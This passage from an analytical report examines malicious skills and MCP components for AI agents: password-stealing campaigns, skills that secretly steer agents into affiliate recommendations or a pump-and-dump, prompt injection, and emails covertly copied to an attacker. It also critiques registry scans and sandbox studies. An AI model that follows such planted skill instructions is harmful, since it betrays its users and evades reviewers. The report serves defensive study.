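Two of them, which appeared on 17 May, were presented as assistants for users of TradingView, a charting service for traders. They used the same false installation requirement as the January campaign, but with a different password stealer and a new server. A skill called omnicogg was presented as a way to connect agents to services such as Reddit and Spotify. It delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the January skills, in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. JFrog, a software security company, had publicly reported omnicogg in March, but anyone could still download it in mid-May.

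The other two skills stole no passwords and depended more on the agent itself. Money-radar offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. On each use, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The user saw what looked like expert advice. The publisher could change the list at any time, so reading the skill before installing it would not have shown what it would recommend later.

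Letssendit had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought the token first, at the lowest price, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. Its report explains how the scheme makes money but does not identify anyone who lost money.

"Malicious" therefore covers very different things here. Many ordinary comparison websites earn commission, and money-radar would be much like them if it had disclosed the links to users. Unit 42 had stronger grounds for suspicion because the skill used a website that had featured in earlier attacks. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 did not estimate how many people had used them.

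### A genuine publisher's package

For several hours in November 2025, Postman's official MCP server package contained malware. Postman, which is unrelated to Postmark, makes software for developers, and the package lets agents work with Postman's services. Installing only from the real publisher helps users avoid imitations, but it would not have protected them from this malware.

The Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm spread through npm by stealing developers' publishing keys and using them to infect their packages. Aikido, a security company, dates the worm's first wave to 16 September and its second to 24 November. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Sam Chehab of Postman explains how it reached the company. At 9 pm Pacific time on 23 November, an automated build downloaded infected packages from another project because the build's repository had no lockfile, which sets the exact version of each dependency. The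 build had access to a publishing key, and 17 of Postman's packages accepted that key without a second login step. Within fifteen minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each of the 17 packages.

In *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack*, Chehab (2025) gave users a list of affected packages that includes the MCP server. According to OSV (2025), the malicious code stole passwords and keys, published them on GitHub and could destroy the user's home folder. The worm compromised the MCP server along with everything else the key could access, and was not aimed at agents.

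Postman's staff noticed the unusual activity just after midnight and revoked the keys within half an hour. By 2:11 am they had withdrawn 13 of the packages. npm does not let publishers withdraw packages that other public packages depend on, so the last four stayed up until npm's staff removed them shortly before 8 am. Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but by his timeline the first 13 packages were available for about five hours and the other four for nearly eleven.

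The MCP server probably reached few people in that time, since Snyk's *@postman/postman-mcp-server vulnerabilities* rates its popularity as "Small". One company, NowSecure (2025), told its customers that an infected Postman package, which it did not identify, had run in one of its internal build systems. It replaced the exposed keys and found no sign that anyone had accessed customer data.

Takeover and negligence are hard to separate in this incident, because the attacker needed both an unprotected build and packages that accepted a key without a second login step. Postman has since made that step compulsory for all its packages.

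### A flaw in a popular connector

The incident with mcp-remote involved no malicious intent. This small, free program lets applications such as Claude Desktop use remote MCP servers even if they can connect only to local ones on their own. Many applications had that limitation in early 2025, and companies such as Cloudflare recommended the program in their documentation.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (9 July 2025) showed that a malicious server could make mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer. It demonstrated full control over the commands on Windows and more limited control on macOS and Linux. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. The program's main maintainer, a volunteer, promptly fixed it in version 0.1.16.

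An outsider found the flaw and the maintainer repaired it, which is how advocates of open code hope it will work. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), includes an assessment that nobody was exploiting the flaw. But that assessment dates from the day of the disclosure, so it does not cover any later attacks on people who were slow to update.

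Docker, which sells tools for running software in containers, later retold the story under the title "The Supply Chain Attack", although there was no known attack. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* gives 437,000 downloads as a measure of the scale, but users were at risk only when they connected to a hostile server or over a connection that someone else could intercept.

### Downloads, discovery and commercial interest

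None of these six cases has a victim count, and download figures are a poor substitute. They often sound more alarming when others repeat them. Zenity Labs said that its 1.7 million installs did not represent unique users, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* included that caveat. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called the installs "1.7 million downloads" and put them beside the word "victims", although the article included the caveat.

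Attackers can also inflate download counts. Tenable describes a malicious npm package that reached about 50,000 downloads within days because its publishers had uploaded more than 700 versions for bots to download. Tenable's researchers used an ordinary laptop to add 17,000 downloads to their own test package in about an hour. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a component is trustworthy or that it has harmed many people.

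Download figures can also be too low. npm does not count reinstallations from a copy already on the user's computer. A single download by a software company may expose all its customers. People whose passwords a skill has stolen may never learn how it happened.

Discovery is selective too. Security companies scan large public registries for patterns they already know, so they are more likely to find hundreds of near-identical skills than one careful attack on a particular company. They also have more reason to write about an attack that is large or the first of its kind.

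The six cases are a poor test of whether outsiders or registries find malicious components first, because when a registry rejects a component before listing it, there is usually no incident to report. Outsiders found five of the six, which seems to favour the advocates of openness, but that may be partly because registries' early rejections are missing from the count.

Most of those who reported these incidents also sell protection against them. Koi ended its account of postmark-mcp with a pitch for its own product, and its report on ClawHub introduced a free scanner. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, now offers Koi's software, so Koi and Unit 42, two of the main sources on ClawHub, are not commercially independent of each other. The Next Web made a similar point about Zenity's free tool for testing skills.

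Security companies have a commercial interest in reporting these incidents, which is a better reason to doubt their estimates of scale than their descriptions of what a component did. Other people can examine the same files, and in several cases they did. Postmark confirmed that the npm package was an imitation that copied users' email, and three organisations separately examined the ClawHub skills. Nobody outside Koi can check its guess of 300 affected organisations in the same way.

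Companies that suffer an attack have an incentive to understate it. Postman published an unusually detailed account of its mistakes, but its timeline suggests the exposure lasted longer than the six hours it reported.

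## Scans of whole registries

Reports of individual attacks cannot show how common malicious skills are, because they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Several teams have therefore scanned whole registries automatically. They flagged from about 3 to 49 percent of the skills, depending on the scanner and the registry, and much of that variation comes from differences between the scanners rather than between the skills.

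### How a scan works

*Agent Skills in the Wild*, which Liu, Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, follows the usual steps for a registry scan and documents them better than most. The team collected 42,447 listings from two registries. It discarded 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared, along with duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions and skills not in English. That left 31,132 skills.

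One program then searched every skill for known patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address or text that tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions. A second program looked for subtler signs, such as invisible characters. A skill became a candidate if either program flagged it. Both programs flagged only 128 of the 12,847 candidates.

In the last step, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked whether the suspicious part of each candidate was dangerous in context. Pattern matching cannot do this, because a skill that reads a password to log in to its user's email can match the same pattern as one that steals the password. The rules were cautious, requiring more confidence to clear a skill that the pattern search had picked out than to confirm a problem. The scan flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1 percent.

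To measure accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing the scanner's results, and found a weakness in 63. The scanner flagged 60 skills, and 52 of those flags were correct, a precision of 86.7 percent. Those 52 were 82.5 percent of the 63 skills with a weakness, a measure called recall. The pattern search alone had a precision of 71.4 percent and a recall of 91.2 percent, so the language model removed many false alarms but also some correct flags.

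The model was not fully consistent either. It gave the same verdict on 94.5 percent of candidates across three identical runs, and on 91 percent across three wordings of the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that between 23 and 30 percent of skills actually have a weakness.

### Weakness, carelessness and malice

The "vulnerabilities" in those figures include deliberately harmful code, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and risky functions that may be legitimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues say their scanner cannot reliably tell the three apart. The 86.7 percent precision therefore measures how well the scanner finds risky patterns, and is little evidence of how well it finds malware.

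Nearly half of the flagged skills, 3,985, had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying an exact version of the software they depend on. Another 2,522 had medium-severity ones, such as using administrator rights for no evident reason. The remaining 1,619, or 5.2 percent of all the skills, had at least one high-severity pattern.

The abstract describes these high-severity patterns as "strongly suggesting malicious intent", which overstates the evidence. They include collecting access keys from the computer's settings, which a legitimate skill may do to connect to a service, and downloading and running a script, which many legitimate installers do. The researchers examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23. The others behaved dangerously, but their authors might have been careless. Since only about a quarter of the riskiest skills were clearly malicious,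 the share among all 1,619 is probably lower.

Scanner false alarms are clearest with security-testing skills, which are meant to look for passwords and weak points. The researchers reviewed 60 of these skills that the scanner had flagged and judged about two-thirds to be legitimate tools.

The exclusion of listings with missing repositories probably had the opposite effect, lowering the measured share of malicious skills. These 7,353 listings made up 17.3 percent of the original collection, and malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them, since registries and GitHub delete malware when they learn of it.

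### Snyk's 1,467 "malicious payloads"

The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub in early February 2026, including some that the registry had already removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that 534 of the scanned skills, or 13.4 percent, had at least one critical problem, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Snyk's researchers then examined flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. They did not have time to check every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum.

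The headline of the company's blog post, Snyk (2026), includes the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads". According to the post, 1,467 of the 3,984 skills (36.82 percent) had a security flaw of any severity. That count includes skills that merely read public web pages or have access to a bank account, and it is about nineteen times the number of skills that people at Snyk had confirmed as malicious. The headline also puts prompt injection at 36 percent, but the post's own table gives 2.6 percent for ClawHub.

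Many of the 534 skills with critical flags were quite likely malicious, even though Snyk had confirmed only 76. Snyk scanned ClawHub during the malware campaign described earlier, which relied on getting users to download a program. Its detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9 percent of the registry, or about 430 skills, close to the 414 that OpenSourceMalware counted in that campaign. The two lists quite likely share most of their skills.

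Snyk's own accuracy tests are weaker support. Its critical detectors flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, which the company presents as a false-positive rate of zero. But popular skills are an easy test, and with a sample of 100, the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent. The detectors also caught 90 to 100 percent of the confirmed malicious skills, but the researchers had found those skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged, so this test was unlikely to reveal malware that the detectors missed.

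The blog post also put the chance of a critical flaw at 13 percent for any skill installed in the past month. That figure would apply to a skill picked at random from ClawHub, but people do not install skills at random, so a count of listings cannot establish the risk to them. The clean result for the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh suggests a much lower risk there. The risk may have been higher on ClawHub, where the most-downloaded skill had been malicious for a time.

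### Seven scanners, two registries

Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners directly. They gathered the verdicts that ClawHub and Skills.sh display to users, then checked both registries with a free scanner from the network company Cisco and a set of questions put to OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The table gives the share of skills that each scanner flagged in March 2026.

| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
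|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.93% | – |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Cisco | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |

The registries' published verdicts mark 46.8 percent of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, against 23 percent on Skills.sh, but a good part of this gap comes from each registry's choice of scanners. Cisco's scanner, which examined both registries, found a gap of less than three percentage points. GPT-5.3 found a larger one, so some of the difference may be real.

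All five Skills.sh scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 (31 percent) were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five.

*ClawHub Security Signals*, a later study by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, found much the same. It compared three scanners on the versions of 67,453 skills that were current on 31 May 2026. Some of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and the rest work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the three scanners. SkillSpector flagged 48.7 percent of the skills, VirusTotal 7.75 percent and a pattern search 6.57 percent. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged by all three. After correction for chance, agreement between every pair of scanners was close to zero.

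Koc and colleagues argue that this is to be expected because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks files against about seventy antivirus engines, so it mainly finds known malware. SkillSpector analyzes a skill's instructions and estimates how much harm the skill could do with the access it wants. One skill in the collection copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the login of an app already installed there. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry rated it clean because it openly describes what it does. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the score measures the risk users accept by installing the skill, not whether the publisher did anything wrong.

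Their evidence for this specialisation is less convincing for malware. ClawHub's final verdicts come from an automated review, in which a language model (nearly always GPT-5.5) assesses the scanners' results together with information about the skill's origin. This review classified 206 skills (0.3 percent) as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those and SkillSpector only 14, which Koc and colleagues attribute to SkillSpector's focus on instructions. But they also report that the other 192 had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector therefore flagged all 14 that it had assessed, and the low figure mostly reflects missing scans.

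A skill can be labelled "malicious" without being dangerous to the person who installs it. One of the 206 is a browser tool that advertises ways around the checks websites use to keep out bots. The likely victims are the websites, though a registry may well refuse to carry the tool anyway.

The share of assessed ClawHub skills that VirusTotal flagged also fell between the two studies, from 36.2 percent in March to 8 percent at the end of May. This is weak evidence that skills had become safer, because the registry had roughly quadrupled in between and the studies may have counted VirusTotal's verdicts differently.

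The largest scan so far is by the antivirus company ESET. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), it analysed roughly 900,000 skills and flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious. The malicious share is about 1 in 300, almost exactly the rate of malicious verdicts on ClawHub, but the match may be a coincidence because the two scans covered different collections.

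### Reading the project around a skill

Scanners usually examine a skill folder by itself, although many skills belong to larger software projects. A skill that restarts servers looks alarming if the scanner doesn't take into account that it is part of a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much considering the surrounding project changes scan results.

The researchers started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as serious risks, which gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They excluded skills from ClawHub, which have no surrounding project on GitHub, and skills stored at the top level of their repository. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model then read part of each skill, the project's introductory file and up to three other files, and assessed whether the skill fitted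 the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Of the 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious.

The 0.52 percent figure is a share of the skills that two scanners had both flagged, so it does not measure how common malicious skills are overall. It excludes the great majority of skills, which at least one of the two scanners had passed. Even if the rate held for all 8,153 pairings, it would give only about 42 suspicious cases in a collection of 238,180 skills. The test also left out ClawHub, where most of the known malware had appeared. A model again decided which skills were "suspicious", so some of the 15 may be harmless.

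The method can also clear malicious skills. The attacker who imitated Paperclip copied the entire project, so the skills would have matched the repository around them. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a convincing repository. Two researchers looked at 20 of the flagged repositories and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. That supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but a sample of 18 could easily contain no malicious repositories even if 10 percent of all flagged repositories were malicious.

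Still, the result gives registries a cheap way to sort their flags. Reading the project cost about one cent per skill, even without reusing earlier work, so a registry could check 100,000 skills for around $1,000.

### Why most flags are wrong when malware is rare

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious. That is close to the proportion found by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who started with about 98,000 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by running them. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 14 percent of the rest. It would flag about 14,100 skills, of which only 144 would be malicious.

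| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Not malicious | 13,978 | 85,862 | 99,840 |
| Total | 14,122 | 85,878 | 100,000 |

The scanner flags 14,122 skills, of which 144, or 1 percent, are malicious. It catches nine out of ten malicious skills, but it also wrongly flags 14 percent of harmless ones, which make up almost the whole registry. For half of the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless skill in 700.

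Someone would then have to check the flags. The experts who labelled skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that pace, one person would need between 3,500 and 7,000 hours to review 14,122 skills, or roughly two to four years of full-time work.

Requiring two scanners to agree has limited benefit. If a second scanner had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, both would flag about 2,087 skills, of which 6 percent would be malicious. The number of malicious skills missed would rise from 16 to about 30.

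The scan would still be useful, since about 1 in 5,400 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with 1 in 625 of all the skills scanned. A registry could sensibly use the scanner to decide what to examine next, but deleting everything it flagged would be unfair to thousands of honest publishers.

This depends on malware being rare. During the campaign of early 2026, Koi judged about 12 percent of ClawHub's skills malicious. At that rate, nearly half of the same hypothetical scanner's flags would be correct. This is another reason to take Snyk's critical flags from that week more seriously than similar flags from a quiet month.

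Counting repositories instead of skills also magnifies the effect of false alarms. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, 19.3 percent of the skills on Skills.sh were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9 percent of repositories contained at least one flagged skill, as did 61.4 percent of repositories with more than 1,000 installations. A repository with many skills has more chances to trigger a scanner, so these figures are a poor measure of how many projects are dangerous.

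The same problem makes scans a poor way to test whether popular skills are safer, which is what advocates of openness would predict. Liu, Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in 35.2 percent of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and in 46.1 percent of the others. Both figures are above the study's overall rate of 26.1 percent, so they must cover only part of the collection. Holzbauer and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Skills with more than 1,000 installations were flagged slightly less often than average (16.2 percent), and those in repositories with more than 1,000 stars slightly more often (21.4 percent). If nearly all flags are false alarms, differences this small could appear whether or not popular skills contain less malware.

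### Credentials left in published skills

Passwords and access keys are easier to count, because one can test whether they work. Holzbauer and colleagues counted the 12 working credentials mentioned earlier this way, although their itemised list adds up to 14. Most were for AI services, including four for NVIDIA's and three for the voice company ElevenLabs, and anyone who found one of these could run up charges on the owner's account. Two others were for MongoDB databases and one was for a Postgres database, and these may put the data at risk.

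This is a very small number for a collection of 238,180 skills, about 1 in 20,000. Holzbauer and colleagues suggest that developers who publish on GitHub take more care because they know the files are public. The count is a minimum, since the researchers could not test every kind of key.

Scanners that look for text resembling a credential report many more. A pattern search by Koc and colleagues flagged 1,219 ClawHub skills, or 1.8 percent, for an exposed secret. Some such matches will be expired keys or made-up examples in instructions.

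Snyk published two incompatible figures for the share of ClawHub skills that contain secrets. In its technical report, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found secrets in 34 skills, less than 1 percent, while Snyk's blog post gave 10.9 percent. The higher figure is probably a copying mistake, because both documents also give 10.9 percent as the rate for suspicious downloads. Attackers included some of the secrets on purpose, for example as passwords for encrypted files that virus scanners could not open.

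### What scans cannot reach

A scan examines a skill as it was on one day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills relied on outside material that could change what the agent does later. Their main example is the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It has the agent check the Moltbook website regularly and replace its own instructions whenever there is a new version. They found nothing malicious in it, but pointed out that whoever runs the website could redirect all 1.5 million users' agents at once. A scanner can warn that a skill updates its instructions this way, but it cannot check future versions in advance.

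Publishers can also design skills to get past scanners. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in February. The third part of the series, out by October, analysed 35,878 skills that people or organisations had chosen to submit, so the share of malware among them would not be a fair estimate for any registry. That analysis led to a further VirusTotal post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Skills that do this are the most likely to be missing from every count above.

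Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study in which 7.2 percent of MCP servers had a vulnerability and 5.5 percent showed tool poisoning, which means that a tool's description contains harmful instructions for the agent. These rates are well below the 26.1 percent for skills, but the studies used different definitions, so the gap does not show that servers are safer. Scans of remote servers can cover only the tool descriptions, because outsiders cannot see the code.

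## Studies that run the components and watch what they do

A scanner that only reads a skill often can't determine what the skill will do with a password it collects. Some researchers therefore run skills in a sandbox, an isolated machine that they can monitor. They leave decoy credentials (fake passwords and access keys) there and record where these go.

Suppose a document conversion skill reads one of the fake keys and sends it over the internet. This is probably legitimate if the key goes to the conversion service named in the skill's description, but theft is much more likely if it goes to an unrelated server. Running the skill shows where the key went, but someone still has to compare that with the description.

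A run that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that shows harmful behavior. A harmful step may happen only on a certain date, on a particular company's computers or in a second session, and a short run uses only a small part of what a skill can do. Some harm also leaves few traces. The money-radar skill on ClawHub stole nothing, so a record of its network traffic would have shown only that it fetched a list of financial products.

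### How much running adds to reading

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had the same set of language models judge each of 140 skills (80 malicious, 60 benign) four times, with different evidence each time.

| Evidence given to the models | False alarms (of 60) | Missed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 21 | 26 |
| Files and pattern-scan results | 3 | 52 |
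| Files and a record of a run | 5 | 17 |
| All of these | 5 | 12 |

The record of a run helped most, but running the skills may not explain all of the gain. A different model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the skills in the sandbox with instructions to skip anything dangerous and note why, so the record included a second model's opinion of which steps were unsafe. Also, half of the malicious skills in the researchers' collection came from a benchmark that accepts most of its samples only after they misbehave in a sandbox, which favours any method that runs them.

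*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem because the same model, GPT-5.1, made the judgments both when the skills were run and when they were not. The researchers were looking for skills that do more than the user's task requires, whether or not the publisher means harm. When their system ran the skills, it wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless ones and missed 5 of 100 that overstepped. When the model only read the files, it wrongly flagged 25 and missed 18.

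### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues searched two whole registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, for malicious skills. They first scanned the files for suspicious patterns, using GPT-5.2 to read the instructions, and then ran only the skills that matched.

| Stage | Skills | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Collected in January 2026 | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
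| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed malicious by two researchers | 157 | 0.16% |

Each of the 4,287 candidate skills ran in its own container for up to 60 seconds. The researchers tried each skill three to five times with different inputs, while software recorded its network connections, the files it opened and the programs it started. A skill went on to human review if, for example, it sent out a decoy credential, contacted an address that its description did not mention or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

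Two researchers then independently examined all 762 skills and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They report 94.5 percent agreement, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). They also report only nine disagreements, but 5.5 percent of 762 is about 42, so they presumably calculated the agreement over a smaller set.

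Of the skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox, the reviewers did not confirm 605, about four in five, as malicious. Most of these were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs. Running the skills gave the reviewers far better evidence than pattern matching would have, but people still had to decide what the behaviour meant.

The team's two further checks on its results are weaker than they look. It reports a precision of 99.6 percent, but the malicious skills in that test came from the 157 it had already confirmed. It also treats the registries' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation. The registries had removed 147 by the time the team submitted its paper, and they removed the rest later. But a registry loses little by delisting an obscure skill that researchers have reported, so the removals are only modest evidence that the skills were malicious.

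### How many malicious skills the study missed

The 157 are a minimum, because the other 4,130 candidates may include attacks that the runs did not trigger. Liu, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 413 of these, and two researchers reviewed each one. They classed 4.9 percent as legitimate security tools and 1.9 percent as missed attacks, which needed more than one session to cause harm. The remaining 93.2 percent contained what the team calls dormant triggers, conditions that the 60-second runs never met.

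These shares allow a rough calculation for all 4,130 candidates.

| What counts as malicious | Skills | Share of 98,380 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills only | 157 | 0.16% |
| Confirmed skills and estimated missed attacks | 235 | 0.24% |
| The same, and every dormant trigger | About 4,080 | About 4% |

The middle row adds 78 skills, but that estimate is based on only about eight missed attacks in the sample. Given sampling error, the true number could plausibly range from 40 to 160, which would put the total between 0.2 and 0.32 percent.

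The last row gives an upper limit for these candidates, but it is a poor estimate. The team does not count the dormant triggers as confirmed malware, although it calls them "dormant malware" in its appendix. That label fits poorly with its other results. About 60 of the 413 sampled skills should have come from the 605 that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malware, and most of those were legitimate tools. The sample should therefore have contained more than 30 legitimate tools, but the reviewers counted only about 20. They also found no ordinary harmless skills, which is odd because pattern searches often raise false alarms. Many of the "triggers" are probably the kind of conditions that legitimate programs also contain.

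The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern are a bigger unknown, because the team ran hardly any of them. Two researchers examined 150 for a different test, after replacing 12 they disagreed about. The paper does not describe those 12. If even one was malicious, several hundred more could be among the skills nobody ran.

Other teams have reached similar figures by different methods. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of skillsmp.com, in February 2026 and confirmed 83 (0.49 percent) as malicious. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 98,380-skill study. This time they looked only for skills that expose credentials, which should have lowered the count. But people interacted with the skills over several turns in the sandbox, and the collection included older skills as well as active ones.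 Either difference may have raised the count.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, had language models read about 134,000 skills from three registries without running them. People then reviewed 359 that the models had flagged. The reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1 percent of the total, and set aside another 80 as offensive tools that do not attack their own users. The researchers had set the flagging threshold high to limit manual work, so the count of malicious skills is also a minimum.

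Confirmed malicious skills therefore made up between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 of these collections.

### A few attackers behind most of the malicious skills

One attacker published 85 (54.1 percent) of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Each posed as the product of a different brand, and the brands spanned 15 industries. All 85 contained the same 26 lines, which assured users that their credentials were safe while the skill installed software from the attacker's server.

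Without this one attacker's 85 skills, the share of malicious skills falls from 0.16 to 0.07 percent. The difference between the two registries also nearly disappears. Skillsmp.com had more than twice the rate of skills.rest, but all 85 skills appear to have come from skillsmp.com. Without them, its rate is 0.07 percent, compared with 0.08 percent on skills.rest.

The researchers counted 632 separate weaknesses in the 157 skills, 370 of them in the same attacker's 85 templated skills. They found 84.2 percent of the 632 in the instruction text (SKILL.md) and only 8.5 percent in scripts. Even if all 370 of the attacker's were in SKILL.md, at least 162 of the other 262 (62 percent) were too, so most weaknesses are in the instruction text with or without the attacker's skills. Many of these are ordinary commands that the publisher wrote into the text, such as one to download and run a program.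 Attacks that manipulate the agent made up about a third of all the weaknesses.

The team divides attackers into two broad types. Data thieves, who account for 110 skills, get an outside program onto the user's computer, usually to collect credentials. Agent hijackers, who account for 16, try to override the rules the agent normally follows. One email skill, for instance, included instructions for the agent to send the attacker hidden copies of messages without telling the user. Another eight skills fitted both types, and 23 fitted neither.

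At least 75 of the 110 thieving skills came from the one prolific attacker. Among everyone else, the two types are much closer in number, at most 35 against 16. The statistical test that separates the types also counts the 85 near-identical skills as independent cases, which makes the division look stronger than it is.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found even greater concentration on ClawHub. They collected 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts, two of which had published 569 of the skills (81 percent). The false installation requirement seen in the ClawHub campaign of early 2026 appeared in 607 of the 703 skills (86.3 percent).

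Some of this concentration comes from how the team built the collection. They started from public reports of malicious skills and then searched for others by the same accounts. This favours large known campaigns, so the collection can't show what share of attacks use this deception. The team's description of its benchmark as "runtime-verified" applies only to the 3,214 malicious skills it generated for testing scanners. Two researchers confirmed the 703 real ones by reading them.

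Most of the attack methods were old. Guo and colleagues found that one skill, a calculator that gave an attacker control of the computer, had the same code as a malicious PyPI package except for the server's address. The timing of the attack has changed, because a malicious skill acts while the agent is working on something the user asked for.

Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7 percent) targeted the agent itself, a type of attack with no real counterpart in package malware. One changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to spread a "project" to other agents.

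That 1.7 percent probably understates how much new activity there is, because a few people uploading familiar malware in bulk can easily hide what smaller attackers are trying. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 24 tried to override the agent's rules. Without the prolific attacker's skills, the share could be as high as a third.

Bulk uploads also distort tests of scanners. VirusTotal detected 87.9 percent of the 703 real skills but only 21.6 percent of the whole benchmark, which covers many more kinds of attack. Among the real skills, it detected 99.3 percent of those that installed malware but 3 of the 33 that Guo and colleagues classed as credential theft. A registry that tested VirusTotal on known cases alone would greatly overestimate its protection.

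Counting skills can also exaggerate the number of separate attacks. Chen and colleagues found one piece of malware in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. Stopping one prolific publisher could therefore remove a large share of the known malicious skills.

### What skills can do and what they declare

Skills can expose their users even when their developers mean no harm. Chen and colleagues found 520 skills that leaked credentials, 437 of them through carelessness. Those 437 skills contained 1,371 weaknesses, of which 1,007 were scripts that printed a password or key, as programmers often do while testing. An ordinary program's output might go no further than the user's screen or a log, but a skill's script prints into the agent's context, so someone who can question the agent may be able to get the key out.

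A skill that does its stated job can also do things its user never asked for. Wu and colleagues describe a skill that records periods of concentrated work. When a user asked for a chart of the past seven days, the skill only needed to read that record. But it also instructed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect details of the computer and its command history for sending out.

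To find such cases, the researchers gave an agent realistic tasks, then repeated them with the suspicious action removed. If the task still succeeded, the action was unnecessary. They also counted actions the user's request did not authorise. Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 looked as if they might overstep, and 6,590 (9.6 percent) did so in at least one task. A manual check of 300 of these confirmed about 94 percent. The instruction text caused the problem in 5,541 skills and the scripts in 1,498, including 449 where both did.

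The 9.6 percent is the share of skills that can overstep. Overstepping may be rarer in everyday use, since the researchers wrote tasks to exercise each skill's capabilities. An unnecessary action may also be harmless. Still, the result supports limiting what an agent can do over judging publishers' intentions. When Wu and colleagues rewrote skills so that certain actions required a matching request from the user, excess actions fell by 88.56 percent and every legitimate task they tested still worked. However, the new limits depend partly on the agent following instructions in SKILL.md.

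Pandey and colleagues examined what a skill could do if the agent used everything in it. They ran all but three of their 6,309 listings, without picking out suspicious ones, and had a language model read every file. From the reading, they found evidence that half of the listings could run shell commands, 31 percent could send data over the network and 13 percent could access credentials. In 397 listings, the skill could do both of the last two, so it could steal passwords and send them out.

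The scanner judged far fewer listings, 5.4 percent, to be suspicious or malicious. Offensive security tools made up about a third of all listings with any sign of a threat. Exposure measures how much damage a skill could do, and at its two highest levels, 1,306 listings had a benign verdict and 315 did not. A registry that checks only for malice would therefore approve most of the skills at those levels.

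Publishers' own declarations do little to fill this gap. For the 770 listings that pre-approved tools, the researchers compared those tools with what the folder could do, across the five kinds of access that the pre-approval field can describe.

| Declared tools compared with the folder's contents | Listings | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
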